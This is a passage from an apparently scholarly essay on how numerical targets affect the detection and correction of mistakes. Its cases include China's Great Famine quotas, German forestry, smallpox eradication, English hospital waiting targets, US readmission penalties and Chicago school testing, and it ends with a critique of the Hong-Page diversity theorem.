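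They attribute this to how officials set quotas. Beijing often took more than a year to verify a harvest, so it based each place's quota on output from two or more years earlier and could not easily change it when a crop failed. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. Region A normally harvests 250 tons and region B 170. The government expects harvests to be 20% smaller one year in five. It sets fixed deliveries of 106 tons from A and 29 from B, which would give all three places the same amount on average. In a normal year, A keeps 144 tons and B keeps 141. In a bad year, A harvests 200 and keeps 94, while B harvests 136 and keeps 107. The region with the better land starves, although the two harvests together would have fed everyone.

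To test this, they estimated what the government would have expected each province to produce from its output two years before and its recent growth. They subtracted actual output and compared the gap with death rates in the following year, using provincial data from 1954 to 1964. Deaths rose where the gap was large. They calculate that between 32% and 43% of the famine deaths would not have occurred if every gap had been zero. They call this a crude estimate, and it depends on their reconstruction of targets they could not observe. Even on the higher figure, more than half of the deaths would still have occurred.

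Fan and colleagues agree that procurement was rigid but deny that the rules caused this. After floods in 1954, the government reduced Hubei's deliveries from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tonnes and sent grain in. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, deliveries fell in the provinces where harvests fell. They conclude that Beijing could adjust its quotas when it knew what was happening.

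Fan and colleagues tested who knew about the famine by comparing two decisions. Beijing decided how much grain to move out of each province, while provincial officials decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to hungry villages. In 1959 the provinces were already selling more back where the famine was worse, but Beijing's transfers didn't follow the famine until 1961. This is good evidence that provincial officials knew early, but weaker evidence that Beijing did not, because leaders who knew and chose not to act would have produced the same pattern. Fan and colleagues reply that the peasants were Mao's political base and that he eventually reversed his policies. They also mention that a few officials reported shortages in 1959. Beijing told those officials to solve the problem themselves, and some months later they reported that they had solved it.

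The two explanations are compatible, since exaggerated reports raise a quota and a rigid system keeps it high after the harvest has failed. According to Meng and colleagues, rigidity had a sensible purpose. Local leaders had long under-reported their harvests to keep more grain, and a quota that ignored their reports gave them less reason to lie.

The most direct evidence about targets comes from Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Radical Target Setting and China’s Great Famine*. From 1958 the government assigned most counties a grain yield target according to their location. Liu and Zhou compared neighbouring counties where the assigned target jumped at the boundary, since these counties should otherwise have been much alike. A target one standard deviation higher led to 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960. Counties on both sides of each boundary had the same dictatorship, closed markets and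 frightened officials, so these cannot explain the difference. However, we cannot infer from this result what such targets would have done under a freer government.

Another well-known estimate is much less secure. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces run by full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. It reported that the alternates took more grain, and that political rank alone explained about 17% of the excess death rate. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) compared officials ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, and found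 an even larger difference in procurement. That supports the idea that ambition mattered, but Kung also co-wrote the disputed article, and the 17% figure should not be used.

#### How the leaders found out

On 24 October 1960, Mao learned of the disaster in Xinyang, a prefecture where at least a million people had died, most of them by April. He then sent colleagues to the provinces and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Early in 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the second most senior leader, spent two months around his home town in Hunan. The leaders learned the truth from people outside the chain of officials who had been sending them figures.

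After that, they acted quickly. Grain imports rose from about 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961. Fan and colleagues estimate that deaths fell from about ten million in 1960 to about two million in 1961. Meng and colleagues describe how households again stored and cooked their own food, and peasants again planted strips of sweet potatoes for themselves. Officials sometimes ignored the black market. People could revive these practices because the government had suppressed them for only a few years.

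Whether the famine was an error of method or of goal depends on what Mao wanted. Better reports could have prevented most of the deaths if he wanted well-fed peasants as well as rapid industry, as Fan and colleagues believe, but would have changed little if he was willing to sacrifice the peasants. Either way, the correction was partial, ending the famine within about three years but leaving collective farming in place for two more decades.

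### Foresters and the hundred-year delay

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes a well-known case of a system that lost its variety by optimising for one measure. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony valued forests by their timber yield. They cleared mixed woodland and undergrowth and planted straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, all the same age. The first generation of trees grew very well. In Scott's account, the second did much worse because the plantations had lost the variety of plants, insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile and limited pests.

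The foresters' error persisted without anyone suppressing a report, because a spruce takes 80 to 100 years to reach felling age. A forester would be dead before anyone could judge the second generation of trees. Foresters got fast feedback on timber volume but very slow feedback on soil, so each generation of them had good reason to think they were succeeding.

*Seeing Like a State* presents the episode as "a metaphor" for how powerful institutions simplify what they manage, rather than as forest history, and its table of contents calls it a parable. The history is more complicated. Centuries of felling, grazing and litter-gathering had exhausted much of the land that foresters planted, and conifers were among the few trees that would grow on it. Foresters also disagreed with one another. Karl Gayer, a professor in Munich, published a book in favour of mixed forests in 1886, and Alfred Möller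 campaigned in the 1920s for forests of mixed ages that nobody would ever clear-fell. The profession therefore still had dissenters who kept some knowledge of the alternatives.

Later generations of spruce did not fail everywhere either. Hans Pretzsch and colleagues reported in 2014 that spruce stands on long-term plots in central Europe were growing faster than they had in 1960, probably because of warmer weather and nitrogen from the air. More recent losses are better evidence for Scott's warning. Between 2018 and 2021, drought, storms and bark beetles destroyed trees, mostly spruce, on about 500,000 hectares in Germany. Foresters had planted many of them in lowlands where spruce does not naturally grow, so the damage came from choosing a badly suited species as well as planting only one.

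Timber yield also left out what villagers got from the woods, such as firewood, grazing and fodder. This was an error of goal, at least from the villagers' point of view. They could see it immediately, but they had little power over the foresters.

### What came along with the targets

Fear may have done as much harm as the targets, since Soviet and Chinese officials might have kept just as quiet about bad news without numerical targets. China was also poor. It had few telephones outside the cities, and its railways were still under repair. A richer country would have imported more food after a 15% fall in the harvest.

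Comparing China during and after the famine helps a little to separate the effect of the targets from other causes. Meng and colleagues note that the procurement policy stayed largely the same after the famine, except that the government took much less. Its share of the harvest fell from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% in 1965, and China has had no famine since. This fits the idea that the pressure behind a target matters more than whether the target exists. However, no later harvest fell as sharply as that of 1959, and the government also abandoned the communal kitchens and other extreme policies.

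Disasters also attract more attention than successes, and far more readers have heard of the giant nail than of the growth in Soviet steel. So these cases can't show how often targets lead to disaster.

### China's provinces as a place to try things

When China began to reform its economy in the late 1970s, its leaders wanted growth above almost everything else, yet provinces and counties tried very different policies. Qian and colleagues explain how the country's organisation made this variety possible.

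One model compares two ways of dividing up work. In the first, each division does a complete job, as when a car company has a separate division for each make. In the second, each division performs one function for the whole organisation, such as making all the engines. The Soviet economy resembled the second kind, and its central planners handled about 12 million planning indicators. China's planning was mainly regional, and its central planning commission never handled more than 1,000 indicators.

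In the 1980s, eleven ministries each ran part of Soviet farming. A farm that wanted to switch from grain to vegetables had to deal with nine of them, including those for tractors, fertiliser and irrigation. This made it very hard to change how one district farmed without changing the ministries too. In China, a county government handled most of these matters itself, so it could try something new while the next county carried on as before.

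Small trials make it worthwhile to test ideas that will probably fail. In a simplified version of the model, a good reform doubles output for ever, while a bad one wipes out a year's output before anyone can reverse it. The reform costs nothing to introduce, and the government values each year's output at 90% of the previous year's. Trying the reform everywhere at once is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 9%. Trying it first in one of 30 equal provinces, and copying it everywhere a year later if it works, is worthwhile if the chance is above about 0.4%. But if a reform is very likely to work, waiting a year to copy it mostly delays the gains, and Qian and colleagues find that the specialised organisation then does better.

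China's farm reform began in a couple of counties in Anhui and Sichuan, out of more than 2,000 in the country, where officials let households farm their own plots under contract and keep what remained after meeting a quota. National policy still forbade this when the first villages tried it. Anhui had used a similar system in 1961 to recover from the famine, until Mao stopped it, so people there already knew how it worked. By the end of 1983, nearly all of China's farm households had such contracts. The Soviet government, by contrast, launched a land-leasing reform across the whole country in 1989.

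Regional organisation can't be the whole explanation, because China also planned mainly by region under Mao. Fan and colleagues describe him promoting competition between provinces, counties and townships in 1958. Officials could win by reporting record output, so the competition spread false reports rather than better methods. By 1980, a household that kept its surplus and its neighbours could both tell from what it had stored whether the new system worked.

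#### Did growth really decide promotions?

This case counts against the four-step claim only if growth was a target that officials were under real pressure to meet. *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) found that it was. In its data on top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995, those whose economies did better were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

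That finding has not held up well. Su and Tao, in *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (2024), report that Tao and other colleagues could not reproduce it after correcting errors in the data. Of the nine studies they list on growth and promotion that include provincial leaders, only Li and Zhou's found that growth helped both party secretaries and governors without further conditions. Others found a benefit only for party secretaries, only for governors, only for officials with connections, or only in one period, and some found none. In Su and Tao's own data, which run from 1978 to 2020, growth did not improve a leader's chances of promotion, but having worked closely with a top leader did.

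Their method compares each official with himself at different times, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as ability. This works well for testing whether a burst of extra growth earned a promotion, but less well for testing whether the Party promoted able people, because it removes much of the ability that such a system would have rewarded. Su and Tao acknowledge that the two kinds of test address different versions of the claim. They also point out that the Party's formal assessments covered much more than growth and were not formally linked to promotion. Numerical targets were most demanding for township officials, at the bottom of the hierarchy.

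If Su and Tao are right, China's provinces may have kept their variety partly because their leaders were under less pressure to raise one number than outsiders thought. The reforms would then be evidence that a country can pursue a broad goal and still experiment, but not that it can keep experimenting under strong pressure to meet a single target.

### Smallpox: from counting vaccinations to finding cases

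Smallpox eradication is a better test because its goal was fixed. In 1959 the World Health Organization (WHO) committed its members to eliminating the disease everywhere. The method was mass vaccination, usually with a target of at least 80% of the population.

That percentage was a proxy. Vaccinators could raise their totals most easily by vaccinating accessible groups, such as schoolchildren, often more than once. The people they missed tended to live together in slums and remote villages, where the virus kept spreading. Even accurate figures could mislead, since covering 80% of a country of 500 million leaves 100 million people unvaccinated.

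In December 1966 the American doctor William Foege faced a smallpox outbreak in eastern Nigeria before most of his vaccine had arrived. He had too little for mass vaccination, so he asked missionaries with radios to send runners to nearby villages to find cases. His team then vaccinated the people around each case and in places where the virus seemed likely to spread next. The outbreak stopped although most people in the area had not been vaccinated, and teams elsewhere in West and Central Africa soon adopted the method.

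Foege was less of a rebel than he is sometimes made out to be. Donald Henderson, who directed the WHO's programme, had already included reporting and containing outbreaks in its plans for 1967, and the English city of Leicester had relied on finding and isolating cases in the nineteenth century. Foege showed that this neglected part of the plan could do more to eradicate smallpox than the rest of it. His superiors could accept this without giving up anything they wanted, because eradication was the goal and vaccination only a means.

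India continued to rely mainly on mass vaccination until 1973, when it began sending health workers from house to house to look for smallpox cases. The first searches found thousands that were missing from the official figures, partly because local officials had hidden outbreaks that might reflect badly on them. In response, the programme offered cash rewards to anyone who reported a case. India recorded its last case in 1975, and the world's last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Finding a better method had taken about eight years from the 1959 decision to eradicate smallpox, and India had taken another six to adopt it fully.

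The historian Paul Greenough has documented the campaign's health workers in South Asia breaking into houses and vaccinating people by force. This coercion did not in itself prevent the organisers from correcting their method, although it probably gave some families a reason to hide their sick.

### What made correction possible

The WHO's campaign against malaria is a useful comparison because the same organisation ran it in the same period with the same kind of goal. From 1955 it relied mainly on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT, following a standard procedure, and its organisers saw little need for further research. Mosquitoes became resistant, and in 1969 the WHO gave up on eradicating malaria worldwide in the near future. Malaria is much harder to eradicate, so a more flexible campaign might have failed too, but its organisers would have had other methods ready when DDT stopped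 working.

A shared goal was therefore not enough, and neither was regional organisation, which China had during the famine. In both favourable cases, people could also check the results without relying on the officials being judged. Smallpox caused an unmistakable rash in most victims, so a schoolchild could report a case and a visitor from another country could confirm it. Farmers in Anhui could weigh their own grain. During the Great Leap Forward, villagers could also see that their stores were empty, but they had no way to get that information past the officials above them.

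The trials were also small enough that failure would have done limited damage. If Foege's plan had not worked, one district would have had a worse outbreak while the other vaccinators carried on. If household farming had failed, a few counties would have needed grain from elsewhere. By contrast, in 1958 Chinese leaders introduced communes and communal kitchens almost everywhere within months, so when the harvest failed there were few ordinary villages left to compare with or copy.

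Somebody in authority also had to tolerate the departure from policy. Anhui's leader, Wan Li, protected the villages that divided up their land, and Henderson backed Foege's method. Both men could do so because the departure promised to serve a goal their superiors already held. An official who proposed slower growth in exchange for cleaner air would have been asking his superiors to change their goal, and he could not have justified that with any number of successful farm trials. Smallpox eradication avoided this difficulty because almost nobody wanted to keep the disease, whereas German foresters and villagers disagreed about what a forest was for.

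## Field studies of targets in schools, hospitals and public offices

In 2000 the English government set strict limits on how long patients could wait for planned hospital treatment. Scotland, which had shared England's health policy until the year before, decided not to. Historians of famine and central planning can rarely compare two similar places at the same time, one with a target and one without. Economists have used this comparison, and others like it in American schools and hospitals, to find out whether effort follows a target and whether people manipulate the figures. Both questions concern the second step of the chain. The studies contain much less about the third and fourth steps, in which alternatives disappear and mistakes go unrepaired.

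### Waiting times in England and Scotland

English hospitals had to ensure that by March 2001 nobody was waiting more than 18 months for admission, and the limit fell in stages to six months by December 2005. The government published every hospital's results. Managers of hospitals that missed the target could lose their jobs, while successful managers gained more freedom. Academics called the policy "targets and terror". Scotland had a limit of 12 months for most of this period, but it did not publish each hospital's waits or threaten managers.

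Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used hospital records from April 1997 to March 2004, leaving out the year in which Scotland took over its own health policy. They subtracted the change in Scottish waits after 2000 from the change in English waits, assuming that the two would have changed by the same amount without England's targets. By this measure, the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and took 55 days off the wait that one patient in ten exceeded.

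The estimates imply that the average wait fell by about 4.5 days in England and rose by about 8 in Scotland. The targets therefore account for the full 13-day difference only if English waits would otherwise have lengthened too. That seems likely, because the trends in Wales and Northern Ireland resembled Scotland's. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming & Shaming*, also found that the English regime reduced waits. They compared England with Wales, which had similar policies and resources before 2001 but treated failing hospitals differently afterwards.

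Propper and colleagues then looked for harm elsewhere, such as English hospitals neglecting emergencies or sending patients home early. Emergency admissions and lengths of stay did not change relative to Scotland's. Planned admissions rose by 11%. Patients who would have had very short waits waited about a day longer. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, against an average of 1.7%, and deaths after heart attacks fell by 2.1 points, against an average of 15.8%.

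The comparison covers only two countries, so it also picks up anything else that changed in England. Propper and colleagues therefore compared English hospitals with one another, measuring the pressure on each by the share of waiting patients who would breach the limit unless treated within three months. A hospital under heavy pressure (in the top tenth) admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one under light pressure (in the bottom tenth). It also removed about 180 more patients from its list and suspended about 70 more, which stopped counting their waiting time. Death rates did not vary with pressure. This suggests that the targets did not increase deaths, but also that something else explains why English death rates improved.

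They concluded that the removals and suspensions either reflected better management of the lists or were too few to affect health overall. But their health measures cover only patients whom hospitals treated, so they would exclude anyone whom a hospital wrongly removed from the list and who never had the operation.

### Ambulances, emergency departments and an eye clinic

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes many problems with targets, drawing on the reports of English inspectors and auditors. One target required ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some ambulance services reached only 40% in that time. Three years later, after the target had begun to count heavily in their published ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" response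 times to bring them under eight minutes. Their records showed a jump in the number of calls with response times of eight minutes and a drop just after. Services also disagreed about what was life-threatening, and the share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

Emergency departments had to see patients within four hours. Some hospitals cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while officials were measuring waiting times. Others made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. Another target required hospitals to move emergency patients from trolleys to beds within 12 hours, and some hospitals put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

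The improvement in emergency departments was probably real but smaller than the official figures suggested. Those figures had 96% of patients spending less than four hours there in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but there is no obvious reason why they would misjudge it less each year.

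In the worst case Bevan and Hood describe, an eye clinic at a large hospital had a target for patients' first appointments but not for follow-up visits, and it met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

This is consistent with the Scottish comparison. Twenty-five patients going blind would not change a national death rate, and a comparison of averages could miss a hundred such clinics. Bevan and Hood's examples come from inspections, complaints and a few audits, so they show that serious gaming happened but not how common it was. When auditors checked 41 hospital organisations in 2002, they found reporting errors in 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting in only three.

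### Penalties for readmitting patients

In 2010 the American government set hospitals a less direct target when it announced that it would cut payments to those where too many elderly patients returned within 30 days of going home. The penalties began in October 2012, at first for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and can now reach 3% of a hospital's payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. A readmission often means that the first treatment or the aftercare went wrong, but it can also save a patient's life, so researchers worried that hospitals would turn sick people away.

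#### Did more patients die?

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, studied 8.3 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015, divided into four periods of 30 months. The share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of leaving hospital rose by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the government announced the programme. It rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and by another 0.52 once the penalties began. Deaths after pneumonia also rose faster than before, while deaths after heart attacks fell after the announcement.

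Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, used similar Medicare records but tested whether the trend in monthly death rates changed at either date. They found no such change in deaths after discharge for any of the three conditions. For heart failure, deaths after discharge had begun to rise in about 2007, three years before the policy was announced.

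The timing may explain much of the disagreement about heart failure. If the death rate was flat until October 2007 and then climbed steadily, the average would rise half as much from the first 30-month period to the second as between later periods, because the second period would include the low months at the start of the climb. The increases reported by Wadhera and colleagues (0.27, 0.49 and 0.52) fit this pattern closely, even though the trend would not have changed in 2010. Their pneumonia figures (0.04, 0.26 and 0.44) do not fit it, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

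The result also depends on when researchers start counting the 30 days. Between 2006 and 2014, deaths from heart failure inside hospitals fell from 4.3% to 3.5%, while deaths in the month after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2%. If better treatment keeps a dying patient alive long enough to go home, her death is counted in the second figure instead of the first. When Wadhera and colleagues counted all deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant increase linked to the penalties for any of the conditions.

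Results from other studies are also mixed. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* reports that heart failure deaths exceeded earlier trends among white patients but not black patients, and that pneumonia deaths did not exceed them in either group. Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals more and less exposed to the penalties and found that the penalties reduced deaths from heart attacks. Together, these results don't establish that the penalties killed people, but they don't rule out harm to some patients with heart failure or pneumonia.

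#### Did readmissions fall because of the penalties?

The cause of the fall in hospital readmissions is disputed. Gupta attributes two-thirds of the fall to hospitals' responses to the penalties, and about half of that effect to better care. An earlier version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* also examines changes in admitting behaviour, since a hospital can lower its score by admitting fewer returning patients.

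Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, argue that most earlier studies used unreliable methods. Under the program, a hospital with fewer readmissions than expected pays no penalty, and above that point the penalty grows with the number of extra readmissions. If the penalties work, a graph of hospitals' later readmissions should bend at that point. Ziedan and Kaestner found little sign of a bend. Readmissions were also falling for conditions that the penalties did not cover.

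Hospitals may have had little power to respond to the penalty for readmissions. By one official estimate, only about 11% of readmissions are preventable. About two-thirds happen more than a week after discharge, when they depend more on the patient and on other doctors. Trials of ways to prevent readmissions have had mixed results. A hospital might therefore spend a lot on aftercare and still pay the penalty, and more than half of hospitals paid it in every one of the first five years.

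Other work gives more reasons for doubt. *Electronic Health Record Interventions to Reduce Risk of Hospital Readmissions* (2025) cites official figures in which the overall readmission rate stayed at 13.9 per 100 stays from 2016 to 2020. It adds that some of the early improvement may have come from keeping returning patients "under observation", which does not count as a readmission. *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies* (2019) reports that after the penalties began, more patients returned to a hospital other than the one that had discharged them. The first hospital is still penalised for these readmissions, so it gains nothing by sending patients elsewhere, but some may go elsewhere because it has discouraged them from coming back.

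Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, found that the readmission score used to penalise hospitals partly measured who their patients were. The penalties depended on patients in traditional Medicare. Where healthier people had moved to private Medicare plans, the remaining patients would tend to be sicker, in ways the official adjustments missed. Correcting for this across 3,203 hospitals would shift $284 million to $297 million in penalties a year from some hospitals to others. Regulators had already begun comparing hospitals with others that treat similar numbers of poor patients, but that did not remove the distortion.

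### Test scores in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago's school leaders began putting schools with low test scores on probation and making failing pupils repeat a year. The economist Brian Jacob, in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), compared the results with the city's earlier trend and with other large cities in the Midwest. Reading and mathematics scores rose sharply on the test used for these decisions, but younger pupils did no better on a separate state test that carried no penalties. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggests that pupils had gained skills specific to the test and were trying harder on it. Schools also placed more children in special education and spent less effort on science and social studies.

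This is close to what the multitask model predicts, since effort moved to what officials measured. Schools also shifted effort between pupils. Suppose the pass mark is 60, three pupils would score 30, 57 and 90, and tutoring adds five points. If the school is judged by the number who pass, only the pupil on 57 is worth tutoring. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) compared Chicago pupils before and after two reforms that judged schools this way, the city's own in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect there in 2002. Scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. In slides on the study, Neal and Schanzenbach quote a teacher who told the press that staff had orders to "cross off the kids who would never pass", and also those who would pass without help.

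A few teachers simply cheated. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for them in seven years of answers from Chicago pupils. If a teacher corrects her pupils' answer sheets, their scores should leap one year and then stall or fall under an honest teacher the next. So Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gains among all classes from 0 to 1 and calculated

score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

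An ordinary class, with a rank of 0.5 in both years, scores 0.5. A gifted teacher's class that ranks at 0.95 and then 0.6 scores about 1.06. A class that ranks at 0.95 and then 0.1 scores about 1.71.

Jacob and Levitt also looked for improbable patterns in the answers, such as a whole class of weak pupils giving the same correct answers to the five hardest questions. In honest classrooms, the two warning signs rarely appear together. They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year. After 1996 it rose sharply in classes with low scores but did not rise in the others. When the city retested some classes under supervision, the ones they suspected lost much of their gains, while the others kept theirs.

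Cheating in a few percent of classrooms is not enough to explain a citywide rise in scores, and targets elsewhere have produced real learning. Thomas Dee and Jacob, in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), compared states where the act introduced penalties for the first time with states that already had similar ones. They used a national test that officials did not use to judge schools, so schools had no reason to teach to it. By 2007 the act had raised nine- and ten-year-olds' mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. Their reading scores did not improve.

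### Giving officials more discretion

Comparing organisations that give their officials different amounts of freedom also tests the case against control by numbers. Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger's *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018) covers 4,700 Nigerian public projects, such as wells, roads and schools. Independent engineers had assessed how complete each project was and how well it was built, and Rasul and Rogger surveyed the organisations responsible about their management. Completion rates were 18% higher where officials' autonomy was one standard deviation greater, and 14% lower where monitoring and incentives were one standard deviation greater.

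Nobody assigned these management styles at random, and organisations with troubled projects may have responded by monitoring their staff more closely. The measure of monitoring and incentives also included managers' personal judgements of their staff, so the result reflects more than the use of targets.

Oriana Bandiera and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by running a randomised trial, reported in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021). They worked with about 600 officials in Punjab, Pakistan, who bought supplies such as paper and pens for public offices. One group was given more freedom from the auditors who had to approve their purchases, a second could earn bonuses for value for money, a third had both, and the rest carried on as before. Autonomy alone lowered the prices officials paid by about 9% without lowering quality. The bonuses had little effect on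 average.

The average results combine offices whose auditors were prompt with offices whose auditors habitually held up approvals until the end of the financial year. Autonomy saved money mainly where the auditors were slow. Bonuses worked where they were prompt, because an official can't earn a bonus by trying harder while the auditor is holding up the purchase. The trial shows that the better choice depends on whether the official or the auditor is the bigger obstacle, not that discretion always beats incentives.

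The political scientist Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) extends the question to foreign aid, with data on more than 14,000 projects run by nine agencies and eight detailed case studies. Projects did worse in unstable countries whichever agency ran them, but the drop was smaller for agencies that let field staff use their own judgement. Tight control from headquarters worked better for predictable jobs whose results outsiders could check, such as building a road, but badly for jobs such as helping a ministry to run itself, where staff could hit every numerical target and achieve little. The agencies evaluated the success of their own projects, and Honig could not assign projects to agencies at random. His conclusion matches Hayek's expectation that local knowledge matters more when conditions keep changing.

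### What the studies did not measure

None of these studies recorded how many different methods hospitals, schools or offices used before and after a target was introduced. None compared how long places with and without a target took to notice and fix a similar mistake. The field evidence is therefore good for the second step of the chain, but there is almost none for the third and fourth.

Some of the findings concern how much hospitals' results vary, which is only indirect evidence of how much their practices vary. If the readmission penalties had pushed hospitals towards one standard of care, their scores should have moved closer together. Ziedan and Kaestner note that the spread of adjusted readmission rates has not narrowed. In England, waits became less spread out because the longest ones disappeared. But two hospitals can have equal waits even though one bought more beds and the other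 shortened patients' stays, and hospitals that follow identical procedures can have very different results because their patients differ.

Classroom studies examine teaching practices more directly. In a 2007 review of 49 qualitative studies, the education researcher Wayne Au found that high-stakes tests usually narrowed what teachers taught and led them to lecture more, though in a sizeable minority of cases lessons became broader and more cooperative. If most teachers in a district made the same change, their methods would have become more alike. But researchers who interview and observe teachers in a few schools at a time cannot tell how many methods remained across the district, or whether teachers could have returned to the ones they gave up.

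The evidence about delay in correcting errors consists of scattered cases. Bevan and Hood report that auditors in 2001 found nine English hospital organisations that had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, three of them for about three years or more. In five of the nine, the adjustments came to light only after pressure from outsiders. But the adjustments that had gone on for three years by 2001 must have begun before the strict targets of 2000, under a much weaker limit. Nobody has comparable figures for hospitals without any limit, so it is impossible to say whether targets made such errors last longer.

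Hospitals without strong targets could also be slow to correct their errors. In the 1990s, before England had published ratings, a children's heart unit in Bristol had a very high death rate. Staff were distressed and the hospital did not hide the evidence, but nobody fixed the problem until the deaths had become a national scandal. In 2000, by contrast, St George's Hospital in London reported its own run of bad results in heart and lung transplants and suspended the operations itself. According to Bevan and Hood, neither failure would have damaged the hospital's rating under the later system, which did not count those deaths. Staff would still have had to notice these problems by other means.

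Researchers could fill part of this gap with the comparisons they already have. To test errors of method, for example, they could list the ways English and Scottish hospitals scheduled operations in 1999 and in 2005, and check whether English hospitals had become more alike. They could then compare how many weeks hospitals in each country took to change a method that had stopped working because of a later disruption that hit both. To test errors of goal, they would need to find harms that the targets left out, like those at the eye clinic, and date when someone first reported each one and when managers acted.

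### When targets worked

The clearest success was on waiting times, a measure close to what patients wanted and one that managers could improve by treating more people. Readmission rates are further from what patients want, since some readmissions save lives, and hospitals have less control over them. Propper and colleagues suggest other reasons for the English result. Most people agreed that long waits were a problem, so staff may have treated the target as a mission. The government announced the limits years ahead, which gave hospitals time to reorganise, and it also increased spending on health care. The estimates hold up after allowing for spending, but hospitals can probably reorganise more easily when they have more money.

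Independent checks made it possible to tell real improvement from false, though they did not always prevent gaming. In each case, the useful information came from people who gained nothing from a good score, such as surveyed patients or the engineers in Nigeria. Bevan and Hood complain that English officials rarely checked the figures hospitals sent them, and suspect that ministers preferred not to know. They recommend regular audits, unannounced visits, and some uncertainty about what inspectors will measure and when.

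The uncertainty matters because a check can become a target. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical test later run on the death records would have singled him out in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that it would have caught him if he had known about it, since he seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was suspected. He would probably have kept deaths just below the level that triggered an inquiry.

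A target is also safer when its effects appear quickly. A patient knows within months whether she has had her operation, but the value of an education may not be clear for decades. David Deming and colleagues, in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into adulthood. In schools at risk of the lowest official rating, pupils did better on the tests, and years later they were more likely to have a degree and earned more at 25. In schools trying for a higher rating, pupils gained nothing on average, and those with low scores ended up with much less education and lower earnings. The state used the same tests for both groups of schools, and the difference became visible only after the pupils had grown up.

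## Experiments on how groups find and correct mistakes

Experiments can directly test part of the last step of the chain by checking whether groups with more variety are better at finding and repairing mistakes. But the best-known argument that they are comes from a mathematical theorem and a computer simulation.

### Can different problem-solvers beat the best ones?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants for a hard job. It could hire 20 of the top scorers or 20 applicants at random. Hong and Page argued that under certain conditions the random 20 would do better, because the top scorers would tend to think alike.

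A small example adapted from Romaniega's *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) shows how this could happen. Engineers are looking for the best of four engine designs, A, B, C and D, which score 25, 50, 75 and 100. Anna can turn A into B and C into D. Ben can only turn B into C, and Carl can only turn A into B. Working alone, Anna reaches an average score of 75 across the four possible starting designs, while Ben and Carl each average about 69.

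Two engineers with exactly Anna's skills would also average 75, because they would both get stuck at B. Ben and Carl together average about 81, although each is worse than Anna. Anna and Ben together always reach D. Anna and Carl do no better than Anna alone, because she can do everything Carl can.

Hong and Page proved that, under certain assumptions, a large enough random group of problem-solvers will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals from a much bigger random sample. The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a design worse, that no solver can always find the best design alone, and that for every design except the best, some solver can improve it. It also assumes that one solver is better on average than all the others.

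In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called this a misuse of mathematics. She pointed out that the proof needs an extra condition, that no two designs have the same score, and that it relies on unlimited copies of each solver. Suppose there are six solvers, and fifty rolls of a die choose a group, with repeats allowed. The group will almost certainly include all six, who together always find the best design. If the die is rolled 10,000 times instead, the best fifty solvers chosen will almost certainly all be copies of the single best one, who sometimes gets stuck.

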